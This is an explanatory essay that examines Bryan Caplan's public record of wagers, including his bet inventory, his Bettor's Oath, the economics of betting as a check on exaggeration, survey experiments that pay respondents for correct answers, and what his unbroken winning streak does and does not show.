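# Bryan Caplan's public betting record as a check on honesty

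## What is a public betting record, and how does Caplan keep his?

A public betting record is a published list of the bets a person has made on disputed questions, with the terms and result of each. Bryan Caplan, an economics professor at George Mason University, has kept one since 2010, and its earliest entry dates from January 2007. He has bet on inflation, unemployment, elections, the survival of the euro, global temperatures and, more recently, the effects of AI. The stakes are usually between $20 and a few hundred dollars. He typically bets against other economists, fellow bloggers or readers.

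Caplan wrote for the economics blog EconLog from 2005 to 2022, then started his own blog, Bet On It, on the newsletter platform Substack. He is openly libertarian, and some of his bets grew out of arguments in his books, which include *The Myth of the Rational Voter* and *The Case Against Education*. He explained the blog's name in its opening post, also titled *Bet On It*. He wrote that a bet turns vague talk into a precise statement and shows whether two people really disagree about it, and that a long run of results helps outsiders judge how far to trust a thinker. By then he had won all 23 of his settled bets, though he pointed out that he had defended betting long before he had a record to brag about.

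A public betting record is evidence about whether Caplan means what he says, whether he is right, and whether he admits it when he is wrong. The answers can easily differ, since a sincere bettor can be mistaken, and a bettor can win for a reason quite different from the one he gave.

As a child, Caplan thought of betting as something like playing with matches. He kept that view through his twenties, until he met Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted betting markets as a way to pool what people know. Caplan (2016) called the shift his most profound change of mind: "Now I think people who don't bet are knaves." Others in his circle agreed, including the economist Alex Tabarrok. EconLog (2013) approvingly quoted Tabarrok's slogan that a bet is a tax on bullshit.

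The model for such bets dates from 1980, when the economist Julian Simon challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and bet on their price. Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they put $200 on each. Ten years later, all five were cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for the fall in value, about $576. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie reran the bet for the decades since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. She thinks ten years of prices made a poor test, since both men were arguing about the long run.

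### Turning a claim into a bet

Ehrlich could not easily dispute the result, because he had chosen the metals himself. Caplan argues in *Truth Serum* that a bet has force because both sides accept the measure beforehand, so the loser looks silly if he later claims that he really won. Bettors therefore need resolution criteria, a written rule that fixes the measure, the source and the date. Agreeing on these can take a lot of haggling, as it did for Caplan's ten-year bet on European unemployment.

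In 2009 the US unemployment rate rose above Europe's for the first time in decades. Three economists argued in a report published through the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, that the United States now had a serious unemployment problem by the standard usually applied to Europe. Caplan believed that strict labor regulation kept European unemployment high and that the American rate would recover sooner. A bet needs a measurable outcome, so he looked for one that his belief implied. In May Caplan (2009) offered each of the three economists a $100 bet at even odds, with both sides risking the same amount. He would win if average European unemployment over 2009–2018 was "at least 1% higher" than the American rate.

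That wording was already wrong, and he added a postscript saying he meant one percentage point. If the US rate is 5%, a rate 1% higher is 5.05%, while a rate one percentage point higher is 6%.

John Schmitt, one of the three, turned Caplan down. Schmitt said he was not a betting man and that the report had never argued that Europe was better at fighting unemployment. He also expected the European Central Bank to go on making bad policy, so he would not bet against Caplan's forecast even though he doubted Caplan's explanation.

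The Australian economist John Quiggin was willing to bet, but on different terms. In *Betting with Bryan Caplan*, Quiggin (2009) first asked to count prisoners as unemployed, which he estimated would add about 1.5 points to the US rate and only 0.2 to the European one. Caplan wanted to leave prisoners out. Quiggin then proposed a margin of 2.5 points instead of one, Caplan refused, and they agreed on 1.5. *Bet with Bryan Caplan* (Quiggin, 2009) gives the final terms. The stake was $100, and Caplan would win if the average Eurostat harmonised unemployment rate for the EU-15 (the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004) exceeded the US rate by at least 1.5 percentage points over 2009–2018.

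Quiggin noticed that the haggling itself showed what each man expected. If both men's offers were truthful, Caplan expected a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points and Quiggin expected 1 to 1.5. These ranges are close for two economists with such different views of the labor market. Caplan thought the analysis was fair, but replied that even Quiggin's gap was large after subtracting the unemployment that exists in any healthy economy as people change jobs.

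Caplan was also candid about his chances of winning, which he put at about 60% (Caplan 2009). That was high enough for him to expect a profit because it exceeded the bet's break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a bet neither gains nor loses money on average. The break-even probability is the amount risked divided by the sum of the amount risked and the amount to be won. Someone who risks $1 to win $3 breaks even at 25%, because in four such bets he gains $3 from one win and loses $3 from three losses. Caplan risked $100 to win $100, so his break-even probability was 50%, and with a 60% chance of winning he expected to gain $20 on average.

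Caplan was behind for the first few years. Quiggin (2010) estimated in *My bet with Bryan Caplan* that the European rate for 2009 would be 0.3 points below the American one. By January 2012 a gap had opened in Caplan's favor, which Quiggin (2012) put at about 1.5 points in *My bet with Bryan Caplan update*. The gap kept growing, and Caplan (2019) reported in *I Win My European Unemployment Bet* that the ten-year averages were 6.8% for the United States and 10.3% for Europe. The difference of 3.5 points was two points more than he needed to win.

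The contract specified the EU-15, but that data had become hard to find, so Caplan used a figure for what he called the EU-19, which he described as the original fifteen plus the Baltic states and Slovakia. He acknowledged that Quiggin could have held out for adjusted numbers, but Quiggin conceded by email. The written rule was still usable after ten years of recession and recovery, but settling the bet without a quarrel also required the loser's cooperation.

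Caplan and Quiggin never agreed on what the result meant. Caplan called it a small extra piece of evidence that labor regulation causes unemployment. In a reply that Caplan (2019) published, Quiggin said he had failed to foresee European austerity and what he saw as the incompetence of Jean-Claude Trichet, then head of the European Central Bank. Schmitt had given a similar reason for refusing the bet. Caplan's win showed that he had forecast the gap better, but it fitted both explanations, so it could not show why the gap appeared.

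A bet's criteria can also fail to match the question that prompted it. In 2008 Caplan bet that no EU member with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before January 1, 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left 30 days after the deadline. Readers of Caplan's blog have since argued over whether one country's departure was a sensible test of the original dispute, which was about whether the EU was close to collapse.

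### The inventory

Caplan calls the full list his Complete Bet Inventory. Brian McDonald, a student at the University of Chicago, compiled the first version, which Caplan posted in September 2010. It had ten bets, including a couple that Caplan had forgotten, and only one had closed. Each entry quoted the terms, linked to the original blog post, and gave a date and a status. McDonald had swapped the two sides of Caplan's inflation bet with the economist Bob Murphy. Murphy wrote in to point out the mistake, and Caplan had fixed the entry by the next day.

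In April 2016, Caplan (2016) admitted in *Updated Bet Inventory Bleg* that his list of bets was six years out of date and offered to buy lunch for the first person to update it. Dan Osborne volunteered, and within a week Caplan posted 22 bets: nine won, none lost and 13 pending. He took the blame for any omissions and asked readers to email him about them. Readers found other faults. Two entries carried a date in December 2016, more than seven months in the future, and at least one link did not work. Another entry, on whether the government would recover the money it had spent on the 2008 bank rescue, consists of Caplan's offer to make up to five $100 bets and identifies no counterparty. One reader asked whether anyone had accepted the offer and, if not, in what sense Caplan had won.

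Caplan has kept the inventory as a public spreadsheet since January 2020, when he promised to edit it whenever he made a new bet or an old one came due. Caplan (2020) called it a wiki, but a reader objected that it was a Google Sheet that only Caplan could edit. Outsiders can therefore check the record, but he decides what goes into it. The sheet included one bet that he had merely witnessed, and another reader thought that several entries covered bets with more than one opponent, so the number of entries does not quite match the number of wagers. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a set of nine questions on which anyone can predict how Caplan's bets will turn out. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) links the questions to his public inventory.

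The terms are the most useful thing in the list, because they show what Caplan risked as well as whether he won. Break-even probabilities for four of the bets, worked out from the stakes in the 2016 version, cover almost the whole range:

| What Caplan needed to happen | Year of bet | He risked | He stood to win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Paul does not become the next US president | 2007 | $200 | $1 | 99.5% |
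| US inflation stays at or below 5% through 2015 | 2013 | $100 | $3 | 97.1% |
| European unemployment exceeds the US rate by 1.5 points | 2009 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| US unemployment falls below 5% within 20 years | 2013 | $1 | $10 | 9.1% |

If Caplan bets only when he expects to gain, his confidence in winning each bet was at least the figure in the last column. The inventory doesn't list the probability he actually gave each bet. From the entry for the Quiggin bet, a reader can infer only that he thought his chances were better than even, which could mean 60% or 95%. His blog post of May 2009 gives the figure as 60%.

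The record also leaves out refused offers. The Quiggin entry begins with the agreed terms, so it omits Schmitt and the 2.5-point margin that Caplan turned down. There must be many such refusals. When someone asked on Twitter in 2013 why people who favor betting do not bet more, Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet was "like pulling teeth." Andrew Gelman, in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, points out more generally that we hear about some bets and not others.

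### The Bettor's Oath

Besides keeping the inventory of his bets, Caplan has written down what he promises to do as a bettor. *The Bettor's Oath* (Caplan, 2012) takes its form from the Night's Watch oath in the television series *Game of Thrones*, but most of its clauses are practical.

The central pledge is that when someone disputes his words, Caplan will bet on them, refine them or recant. Refining matters as much as betting, since a person who has overstated a claim can retreat to a version he would put money on. When nobody is there to challenge him, he will weigh his words and thoughts as if other oath-takers were listening.

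Caplan also promises to make both conditional and unconditional bets. A conditional bet counts only if some other event happens first. For example, two people might bet on how a new law will affect wages and call off the bet if the law never passes. His inventory doesn't include probabilities, but he promises to give one whenever anyone asks. He says he isn't truly certain of a belief unless he would stake his life on it, and he promises to admit when he isn't certain.

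The clause on losing is the strictest. Caplan says he will admit defeat and pay promptly, "never protesting that I was 'really right.'" He must declare any reservations when he makes the bet. Quiggin's objection about American prisons would pass this test, because he raised it before the bet began. Quiggin's remarks about austerity, which he made after losing, are harder to judge. He never claimed to have won, but he did offer a reason why his view of labor markets could still be right.

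Caplan promises not to shame opponents he beats, on the ground that a losing bettor has far more honor than people who only talk. In July 2013, after his colleague Tyler Cowen suggested that enthusiasts for betting simply enjoy seeing others get their comeuppance, Caplan quoted this promise in *The Silence of the Bets* and denied having that motive. The promise covers only people who bet. When Caplan announced his win over Quiggin, he praised him warmly and, in the same sentence, scorned the defenders of European labor regulation who would not put up any money.

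Caplan ends the oath with a joke, pledging to keep it for all the days to come unless something in it turns out to be wrong, a possibility he puts at 3%. One reader asked whether he would give odds of 32 to 1, roughly the break-even odds for a 3% chance.

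## Why would a bet make anyone more honest?

Tabarrok's slogan came out of an argument over the 2012 US presidential election. Nate Silver, a statistician whose blog FiveThirtyEight then ran on the New York Times website, gave Barack Obama a high chance of beating Mitt Romney. Joe Scarborough, a television host on MSNBC, said that anyone who thought the race was not a toss-up was an ideologue. Adweek's *New York Times Public Editor Gets it Wrong* quotes Silver's reply on Twitter, "If you think it's a toss-up, let's bet." Silver offered to bet $1,000 and later doubled the stake, according to Mediaite's *NY Times' Public Editor Deems Nate Silver's Wager On Obama Win 'Inappropriate'*.

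Margaret Sullivan, the Times's public editor, judged the paper's conduct on behalf of its readers. She agreed with Silver about the statistics, but in *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012), she called his offer to bet inappropriate for a Times journalist and said it would help critics who wanted to paint him as a partisan.

Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, argued there in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* that she had it backwards. He said Silver did not have to back Obama. Silver's model implied that Obama had a 75% to 80% chance of winning, or odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, so Silver should have been willing to let a coin toss decide which side of a modest bet he took at those odds. Tabarrok even wanted the Times to bet part of Silver's salary this way and tell him which side he had held only after the election. He argued more generally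 that "a bet costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter," so a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.

### What exaggeration costs

Suppose someone says in public that an event has probability q but privately believes the probability is p. He then bets at odds that match his words, staking qS to win (1 − q)S, where S is the two sides' stakes added together. This makes q the break-even probability of his bet. By his own lights, he will win (1 − q)S with probability p and lose qS with probability 1 − p. On average he expects to gain

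p(1 − q)S − (1 − p)qS = (p − q)S.

If S is $100, a pundit who says 90% has to risk $90 to win $10. If he really believes 90%, he expects to break even. If he privately thinks the chance is 50%, he expects to win $10 half the time and lose $90 half the time, for an average loss of $40, which is Tabarrok's tax.

The formula depends on what the pundit believes, not on whether it is true. Someone who is sincerely 90% sure of things that happen only half the time will also lose $40 per bet on average, but he doesn't expect the loss, so it can't deter him. Betting therefore discourages exaggeration in advance but reveals honest mistakes only after the results arrive, which may take many bets.

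The tax also depends on the odds. Silver's tweet seems to offer a bet at even odds. At those odds, a forecaster who believed Obama had an 80% chance would expect to make $600 from a $1,000 bet. One who secretly believed 55% would still expect to make $100, so he would make the same offer. The bet was a better test of Scarborough, who could have accepted without expecting to lose money if he thought the race was a toss-up.

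Tabarrok's coin toss deals with Sullivan's worry about partisanship, at least if Silver doesn't learn which side he holds, but it also removes the tax. The forecaster's expected gain on the other side of the same bet is (q − p)S, the negative of the earlier figure. The pundit who says 90% and believes 50% expects to lose $40 if the coin comes up heads and gain $40 if it comes up tails, so his average expected gain is zero, whatever number he announces.

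Tabarrok thought his scheme would make Silver "very interested in the accuracy of the forecast." That doesn't follow for a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about his average winnings. A forecaster who dislikes risk has a weak reason to be accurate, because honest odds make his winnings vary least. In the example, the standard deviation of his winnings is $50 if he announces 50% and $64 if he announces 90%.

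The forecaster faces the full penalty again if an informed opponent picks the side. Suppose both privately think the chance is 50%. If the forecaster announces 90%, the opponent bets against the event, and if he announces 10%, the opponent bets on it. Either way, the forecaster expects to lose $40. He can avoid an expected loss only by announcing what he believes. Caplan's promise in the Bettor's Oath to bet, refine or recant puts him in a similar position, although he can still haggle over terms, as he did with Quiggin.

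### Are the stakes too small?

The tax shrinks with the stakes, and most of Caplan's stakes are small. A commenter at Econlib (2016), which hosts EconLog, doubted that all his outstanding bets added up to $1,000 and called the sums a pittance next to his salary. A reader of Caplan's blog made a similar complaint, contrasting academics who bet $1,000 with entrepreneurs who gamble everything they own. If a bold prediction gets a pundit $500 worth of attention, a $40 tax won't stop him from making it, and the bet may even bring him more attention.

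But losing a bet can also be embarrassing. Suppose that losing in public would hurt the pundit as much as losing another $500. If he says 90% but believes 50%, he expects $250 of embarrassment on top of his $40 loss. If he believes 90%, he expects only $50 of embarrassment. The $200 difference is five times the $40 loss, so even a $100 bet can discourage exaggeration if people notice who lost and remember it. However, sincere people also risk embarrassment, and some of them may prefer not to bet at all.

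Another commenter responded to people who say they are too risk-averse to bet. The commenter argued that anyone confident enough in a claim to support a policy that restricts other people's freedom should be confident enough to risk a tiny fraction of his own wealth on it. This is a fair challenge to someone who demands drastic action, but it applies less to someone who is only speculating.

### A tax on ideas?

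Cowen has objected to Caplan's view of betting for years. In a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib (2009), Cowen feared that an obligation to bet would become "a tax upon ideas." Caplan's first reaction was that it would tax false ideas. He then conceded that it could tax thinking out loud, but decided that it would tax only people who think out loud and refuse to back down after constructive criticism.

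The arithmetic partly supports Caplan, since someone who floats an idea and gives it a 10% chance can bet on it at 10% without expecting to lose. But agreeing on terms takes time, and famous people get more challenges than they can answer. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado noted that Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as Dourado himself and probably found the constant challenges exhausting. Dourado also worried that a norm of betting would push people toward conventional views, which nobody would ask them to bet on. Some poorly founded ideas turn out to be true, and a community that stops voicing them may take longer to find out which. Dourado still thought that Tabarrok was basically right and that observers can learn something from a refusal to bet.

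It is less clear how much others can learn from a refusal to bet. Caplan went too far when he wrote in Econlib (2021) that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. A post on EconLog compared demands to bet with boys daring a friend to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he won't, though he might simply be polite.

Sometimes the proposed bet is also a poor test of the dispute. In 2009 the economist Greg Mankiw challenged Paul Krugman to bet on the Obama administration's growth forecast. Barkley Rosser, commenting on Caplan's post that year, said Krugman was right to ignore the challenge, since growth could fall a little short of the forecast even if the stimulus worked. Other commenters replied that the two men had been arguing about the forecast itself and that Krugman could have proposed a better measure.

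Cowen raised a different objection in February 2016, after losing a bet with Caplan on US unemployment. He said that betting locks people into positions, gets them rooting for an outcome and turns the result into a contest over status. Caplan answered in a post for Econlib that betting locks people in only by making them say clearly what they think. He argued that a clear result then shakes the confidence of whoever was wrong. He saw no harm in rooting for an outcome unless the bettor could change it for the worse.

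This does not fully answer Cowen's point. A bettor may find it harder to change his mind during a ten-year bet because he has staked his reputation on one answer. A reader pointed out that the bettor could offer to buy his way out or make an offsetting bet with someone else. That would limit his losses, but he would still have to admit publicly that he had changed his mind, which is the part people find hard.

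### Do bets reveal beliefs?

Cowen also argued that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Most people have far more money in savings than they will ever bet with a colleague, so their investments might be a better guide to what they believe. Caplan replied in 2009 that each investment is a bet on many things at once. Someone who buys a stock index fund is betting on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and the extra return investors demand for taking risks, but only as far as these affect share prices. A bet with a colleague can be limited to a single question. Caplan agreed, though, that people who give investment advice should be ready to say what they own.

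In his 2021 post, Caplan addressed Cowen's toughest version of the argument, that anyone with real foresight should be running a successful hedge fund. Suppose Caplan predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% within a year. If the stock market already expects this, share prices will reflect it and he has no reason to buy, but he can still profit from betting with a person who disagrees. Someone can therefore sincerely believe a forecast without investing on it. One reader objected that if the market already agrees with Caplan, winning the bet only means that he has found a sucker. That may be right, and it would make the win weaker evidence of unusual insight, but it doesn't show that Caplan was insincere.

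The economics blogger Noah Smith doubted that bets reveal even sincerity. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), he described a bet with the economist Brad DeLong, who gave him 50-to-1 odds against US inflation going above 5% by July 2015. Smith would break even on average if the chance of that was about 2%, so an observer would naturally conclude that he thought it was higher. But Smith had also bet the other way with Patrick Chovanec, giving him odds of 25 to 1, so he couldn't lose overall, whatever he believed about inflation. The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. Otherwise, he would lose one dinner and win one.

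Smith argued more broadly that a bet's risk depends on everything else a person owns. Someone with a lot of cash in the bank might bet on high inflation as insurance, because inflation would reduce the value of his savings. A bet can also be an emotional hedge. Smith said he might bet on Sarah Palin becoming president to console himself if she won. He also admitted making the DeLong bet largely to publicize how low inflation was and to have an excuse to go out for pizza. He agreed with Cowen that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing."

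Caplan replied in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can tell from a stranger's portfolio what he thinks about economic policy. Most people rarely change their investments, even though they often change their minds. Caplan's example was Cowen himself, who "changes his mind a hundred times a day" but had followed the same simple financial strategy for years. Caplan argued that people keep separate mental accounts, so they think much harder about inflation when they bet on it than when they choose a pension fund.

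Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that portfolios would reveal beliefs if trading cost nothing and there were an asset for every possible future, but there are far more possible futures than assets. He thought bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily," which seems right. To bet without revealing his beliefs, Smith had to find two people who would give him very different odds on the same event, and few bettors go to that trouble. A complete public list of bets would also expose a trick like his, although it wouldn't show how much money the bettor has.

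### Paying for correct answers

If Tabarrok is right, people should say fewer things they don't believe once a wrong answer costs them money. Political scientists have tested a version of this in surveys. Democrats and Republicans often disagree on factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and each side tends to favor the answer that makes its own party look good. Researchers wanted to know whether the two sides really believe different things.

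*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. In the first, some respondents earned lottery entries for correct answers, worth about 17 cents each on average. In the second, some were paid between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The researchers scored all answers from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. According to figures in a later review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019), the lottery cut this gap from 12% of the scale to 5%, and the direct payments from 15% to 6%. A payment of $1 per answer cut it by 80%.

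Some respondents could also earn a smaller sum for answering "don't know." They chose that answer 46% of the time, compared with 15% when it paid nothing. Many people who would otherwise have picked a side apparently had little idea of the answer. Silence from them would have been an improvement, though Caplan's critics worry that betting will silence people.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked five questions in each of two national surveys, from 2004 and 2008, on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They set a time limit to discourage people from looking up the answers, and paid some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of errors that flattered a respondent's own party minus the percentage that flattered the other side. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1.

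In the 2008 survey, a third group received no payment but saw a message saying it was really important to answer as accurately as possible. Bias was 9.9 points among people who received neither payment nor message, 3.8 among those paid $2 an answer, and 3.4 among those who saw the message. The message worked about as well as the money, which counts against the idea that people need a financial incentive to be honest, though Bullock and colleagues found no clear effect from a similar request.

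Tabarrok and Caplan welcomed the Bullock experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) took an early version as evidence that respondents did not believe what they were saying, and Caplan wrote in Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter: Experimental Edition* that the effects were so large they surprised even him. But Bullock and Lenz point out that payment may either stop people from giving answers they know to be false or make them think harder about a question they would otherwise have answered with a partisan guess. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A bet could also work in either way, but it would make people more honest in the usual sense only if it stopped them from giving answers they know to be false.

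There is better evidence that some people knowingly give false answers. Bullock and Lenz describe a study in which researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was obviously bigger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters.

The experiments that most resemble real bets concern Trump's claim that fraud cost him the 2020 election. Paying for correct answers is a poor way to test whether people believe this, because respondents who distrust the researchers may just say what they think the researchers want to hear. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by asking Republicans in late November 2020 to predict who would be president on January 21. They then let each person choose one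 of two tickets for a $100 prize draw. One ticket could win only if Trump was president on that date, and the other only if Joe Biden was. Without money at stake, 26.6% predicted Trump. With the prize, 20.9% chose the Trump ticket. About a fifth of those who had predicted Trump apparently didn't think he was more likely to be president.

In July 2021, rumors spread that Trump would be back in office by the end of August. Graham and Yair randomly assigned people either to make an ordinary prediction or to choose a ticket for a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% of the first group and 14.5% of the second said Trump would return, a difference well within chance. Nearly all of those who said so seem to have meant it. A bet doesn't deter them, just as it doesn't deter the pundit who is sincerely 90% sure and wrong.

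Unlike Caplan, survey respondents can win money but can't lose any of their own. The researchers choose the questions and terms, so respondents don't have to find an opponent or agree on how to settle a bet. They also answer in private, whereas a pundit bets in front of readers who may admire him for being bold or mock him for losing. The surveys show that small rewards can change what ordinary people say about politics, but they don't measure what happens when a commentator with a reputation to protect must pay up in public.

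## What does the winning streak show?

By early 2022 Caplan had been betting in public for fifteen years and had never lost. He had 9 wins in April 2016, 14 in June 2017 and 20 on January 1, 2020. His 23rd came in January 2022, as he reported in *I Win My Education Bet with David Henderson*. Metaculus still listed him as unbeaten in March 2024.

Caplan concedes that a single bet is weak evidence. In *What a Bet Shows*, he wrote that someone who offers 1,000-to-1 odds and loses may only have been foolish about the odds, but that a person who wins 14 bets out of 14 "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment." He compared one bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins by luck, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. After his 21st win, in August 2020, Caplan called a consistent record "almost all signal," though he admitted that he had foreseen neither the pandemic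 nor the stock market's quick recovery.

### Easy wins and hard ones

A tally counts every win equally, and some of Caplan's were very easy. His bet that Ron Paul would not become president had a break-even probability of 99.5%, so winning it is hardly evidence of anything. Steve Pearlstein bet him $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the 2016 Republican nomination. A commenter on Caplan's 2016 post about the result said a prediction market paid 10 to 1 on Cruz. Those odds implied that Cruz had about a 9% chance, so Caplan got even money on an outcome that was roughly 91% likely.

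His bet on gas prices was much harder to win. In January 2008 he bet $100 at even odds that gas would cost $3.00 or less, in 2008 dollars, in the first week of January 2018. One reader remembered sensible people predicting later in 2008 that gas would stay above $4 for good. Another recalled Caplan's reasoning that price spikes usually fade within a few years. The economist Scott Sumner, who reviewed the record on Econlib in January 2020, thought Caplan might have lost without the fracking boom.

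The bet with Cowen is harder to grade. In September 2013 Cowen staked $10 against Caplan's $1 that US unemployment would not fall below 5% in the next twenty years. The rate fell below 5% in less than two and a half years. At those odds, Cowen needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Caplan needed only about 9%. The result therefore counts more against Cowen's forecast than in favor of Caplan's. Cowen replied that weak wage growth should still make Caplan doubt that labor markets return to normal quickly. Caplan agreed there were broader questions but thought the bet had settled a narrower one.

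In 2011 many futurists expected cheap online courses to draw students away from traditional colleges. Caplan disagreed because he thinks a degree mainly shows employers that a graduate is intelligent, hard-working and willing to conform. In his view, if mostly "the lazy and the weird" choose an easier substitute, employers will notice and few students will choose it. David Henderson, a fellow EconLog blogger, bet him $100 at even odds. In 2009, 29.6% of Americans aged 18 to 24 were enrolled in four-year colleges. Caplan would win if the 2019 figure was at least 26.7%, and it was 30.4%.

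Caplan had forgotten the end date and thought the bet had another year to run. Henderson (2022) looked up the number, conceded to Caplan, and announced his loss on the blog. Both men noted that the pandemic might have changed the result if they had used 2021 data. The result fits Caplan's theory of education, but it also fits the simpler idea that big institutions change slowly.

Caplan has repeated this bet with other people. Samuel Knoche, then a student at Fordham University, paid Caplan $500 upfront. Under the terms Caplan published in *Education*, Knoche gets $1,200 if the 2025 enrollment rate is more than 10% below the 2015 rate of 29.9%, and $200 if it isn't. The $200 is mostly interest, with a little extra because Caplan's heirs keep everything if Caplan dies first. Caplan wrote that Knoche would win at 26.6% or less, but a 10% fall from 29.9% gives 26.9%. Caplan seems to have carried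 over the threshold from the Henderson bet.

Knoche's chances looked poor. The four-year enrollment rate rose from 28% in 2012 to 31% in 2022, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *The Condition of Education 2024* (2024). But the figures come from a household survey that the Census Bureau carries out each October, and the federal government was shut down in October 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics confirms in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* that nobody collected the October data then or later. Rodgers, in *A Missing Piece*, is confident that the missing data include the annual education questions, so there may be no official number to settle the bet. The contract gives Knoche a refund with 3% interest if the data series is discontinued, but it has no rule for one missing year.

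### How unlikely is a perfect record?

Sumner started from the fact that 20 correct coin-toss predictions in a row are a million-to-one event. He thought the average bet on Caplan's list was close enough to even odds to make the record extraordinary. But even odds are not the same as even chances, as the Cruz bet shows. If a bettor has the same chance of winning each bet, and the results are independent, his chance of a perfect record is that number multiplied by itself once for every bet:

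| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning 20 out of 20 | Chance of winning 23 out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 8 million |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 12% | 9% |
| 95% | 36% | 31% |
| 97% | 54% | 50% |

Sumner recognized that many of the bets were better than coin tosses. He said he would have taken the same side on most of them and expected to win about 16 of the 20. That is an 80% chance per bet, which makes 20 straight wins unlikely but far from a million to one. Sumner made this estimate after he knew the results, so he may have overestimated how predictable they were, or overcorrected for that bias.

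Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* that he thought Caplan had been lucky on a couple of bets, but that 21 wins out of 23 would still have been impressive. That record would be impressive if the bets were coin tosses, because the chance of at least 21 wins would be about one in 30,000. If Caplan had an 80% chance of winning each bet, it would be 13%.

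A bettor with an 88% chance of winning each bet would win 23 in a row only about 5% of the time, so Caplan's typical chance was probably higher than 88%. This rules out ordinary luck as the whole explanation. But a high chance of winning can come from knowing more than other people or from picking easy bets, and the tally isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

The bets are not fully independent either. Caplan bet that US unemployment would fall below 8%, that it would fall below 5%, and that it would end up well below Europe's. A strong American recovery helped him in all three. He also bet that inflation would stay under 10% in the years up to 2015, and in 2013 he made another bet that it would stay under 5%. He had not lost the first bet by then, so winning the second all but guaranteed winning both. His 23 wins are therefore weaker evidence than wins on 23 independent bets would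 be.

A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post objected that 14 wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects, because expertise is specialized. Caplan sees the variety as a strength. His range of wins suggests that he has some general skill, but it gives little reason to defer to him on any one subject.

### Choosing the bets

Selection is the effect that choosing which bets to offer, accept or refuse has on a betting record. The crudest kind would be to publish the wins and hide the losses. When Caplan published *My Complete Bet Inventory* in 2010, nine of the ten bets were still open, so he could not have hidden a later loss without readers noticing. All nine came due by January 2020, and he won them all. If each had been a coin toss, the chance of winning all nine would have been 1 in 512.

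Caplan chooses his opponents. The writer Richard Hanania, commenting on Sumner's post, said that winning at even odds is less impressive "if you're searching online for what seem like the dumbest predictions out there." Sumner agreed that a smart bettor would win all 20 far more often than one time in a million. He also agreed with another commenter that making money in large financial markets, where the people on the other side are better informed, would be more impressive.

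The tennis comparison is flawed because Caplan can choose which bets to take, while a tennis player can't earn a high ranking by entering only the matches he expects to win. Gelman preferred a comparison with baseball, in which a batter needs good judgment about "what pitches to swing at." He thought people come to Caplan with strong, unrealistic opinions and that Caplan is good at turning them into bets. One of Gelman's readers pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he has turned down.

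Picking targets well is still a skill. Another commenter on Sumner's post argued that pundits get attention for bold, vague predictions and explain away the failures. Caplan makes them name a measure and a date, and their predictions become less bold. On this view, the streak is good evidence that confident predictions of upheaval are usually wrong and that Caplan can recognize them. It is weaker evidence that he could beat careful forecasters on a question where they disagree.

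Most of Caplan's bets favor the status quo. He bet that the euro would keep its biggest members, that colleges would keep their students, and that fewer than 300 people would die of Ebola in the United States. One of Henderson's readers concluded that it pays to bet on the status quo whenever someone offers even odds. The bets on gas and unemployment fit this rule less well, because Caplan expected an unusual situation to end. In both kinds of bet he relied on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened in the past. Sumner thought Caplan profits because other people put too much weight on recent events.

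Base rates are a sensible place to start, and many pundits would do better if they used them. But someone who always bets against dramatic change will miss every dramatic change, and he can win for a long time before one arrives.

A count of wins is also weak evidence of calibration unless we know how likely Caplan thought each win was. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things he calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, so he should lose four or five of 23 bets at 80% each. Caplan gave himself only a 60% chance against Quiggin. If he felt that way about most of his bets, 23 straight wins would mean that he was badly underconfident. If he was 97% sure each time and well calibrated, he had about an even chance of a perfect record.

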